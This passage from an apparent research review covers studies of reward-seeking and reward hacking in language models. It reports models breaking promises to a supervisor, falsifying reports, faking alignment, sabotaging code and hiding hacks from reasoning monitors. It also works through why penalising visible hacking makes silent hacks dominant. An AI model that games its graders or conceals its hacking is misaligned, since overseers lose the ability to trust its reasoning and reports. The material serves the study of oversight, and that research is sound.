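The promise task also gave the most worrying result. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that using it would let it finish the job. This time the documents said that the grader rewarded either honesty or task completion, and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

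| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader valued honesty removed most of its promise-breaking. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty. The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

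A change of belief largely stopped the promise-breaking, so it was not an entrenched habit. The dependence on the grader seems to have become more entrenched, and it is harder to remove because training does not penalise a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

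Researchers haven't settled whether later training undoes the tendency or only hides it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning said only that it was "definitely not completely undone". *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the team behind the o3 study, includes the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

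### The replication on Olmo 3

In December 2026, a participant in a course for alignment researchers tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports that the model did not side with the grader more often after this training. This counts against the idea that this kind of training reliably produces reward-seekers, though one failed replication doesn't refute the result for o3.

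*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The model with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be undergoing an evaluation. This suggests that a model's attention to its situation can keep growing long after a shorter run would have stopped, although noticing a test differs from trying to please the grader.

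Olmo 3 and o3 may also have started reinforcement learning from different points. In Olmo 3, remarks about evaluation became common during the imitation stage, then fell sharply during a stage that trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If reasoning about graders fell sharply too, the final stage, reinforcement learning, had little of it to amplify. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and OpenAI has not published enough about the run to compare its starting point with Olmo's.

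Results also differ between model families. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two models to hack rewards, and Højmark and colleagues tested each model with and without that training. In gpt-oss-120b, hacking training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found that gpt-oss models readily went from the hacks they had been trained on to exploits they had not.

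Finally, the models may not have learned the documents' content well enough to use it. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state an implanted belief when asked but fail to use it in a task. A model that doesn't recall the grader's supposed preference will show no gap, whether or not it is a reward-seeker. A replication would have to measure recall during the coding tasks to rule this out.

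### When reward hacking spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to exploit flaws in its reward. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models.

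The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in settings where cheating earned no reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study.

Later safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat removed only part of the misbehaviour. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment showed a similar split between its two labels. By this report's definition, the misbehaviour was not locked in, since more varied safety training worked. This suggests that the earlier training fell short because its chat prompts did not cover agentic tasks.

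Preventing the hacking also worked, as did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not develop, so the reward for hacking cannot have been its only cause. How the model interpreted its own hacking also seems to have mattered. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects.

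Although the environments came from production, the researchers supplied the knowledge of hacks and chose environments vulnerable to them. The study therefore shows what can happen in realistic environments, but is weaker evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced some of the effect with open models. In Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, one of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo that had learned about hacks from artificial documents. So Olmo models can acquire bad habits from reward, whatever explains the null result on reward-seeking. Golechha and colleagues also found more misalignment in runs without a penalty term, where the model reasoned openly about its hacks. They suggest that a similar effect in production training could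 help make a model's written reasoning an unfaithful guide to what it does.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google recorded this problem in a small run that did not contribute to any production model. A penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes as an accident. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

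During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen fewer hacks even though hacking had become more common.

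In a comparable Google run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence about the rise in hacking itself, which might have happened without the penalty. Google analysed existing runs, which may also have differed in other ways.

A simple example shows why penalising the visible sign has this effect. Suppose a model works honestly on 89% of its attempts, hacks openly on 10% and hacks silently on 1%. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6 and a hack earns 0.95. The table shows the average advantage of each behaviour with no penalty, a penalty of 0.5 for open hacks, and a penalty of 0.5 for all hacks.

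| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for open hacks | Penalty for all hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Open hack | +0.31 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Silent hack | +0.31 | +0.36 | −0.13 |

Penalising hacks that the model reveals in its reasoning suppresses them, but it also slightly increases the advantage of silent hacks by lowering the average reward they are compared with. Total hacking falls at first because silent hacks are rare. If training continues, silent hacks become dominant, and the model's reasoning no longer reveals the hacking.

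Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is complete. The model in Google's run already hid some of its hacks at the start. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned.

Reflection tried to penalise the hack itself. When one of Beam's programs passed its tests, a second model inspected the final code for cheating, and flagged programs earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The team monitored the reasoning for signs of intent to cheat but did not reward or penalise it directly. The team also updated the inspection criteria during the run as Beam found new hacks.

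This approach depends on what share of hacks the inspector catches. If a hack always passes the tests and the inspector catches a share d, hacking earns 1 − d on average. To make honest work the better choice, the inspector must catch more than 40% of hacks on tasks that the model can solve honestly 60% of the time, and more than 90% on tasks that it can solve only 10% of the time.
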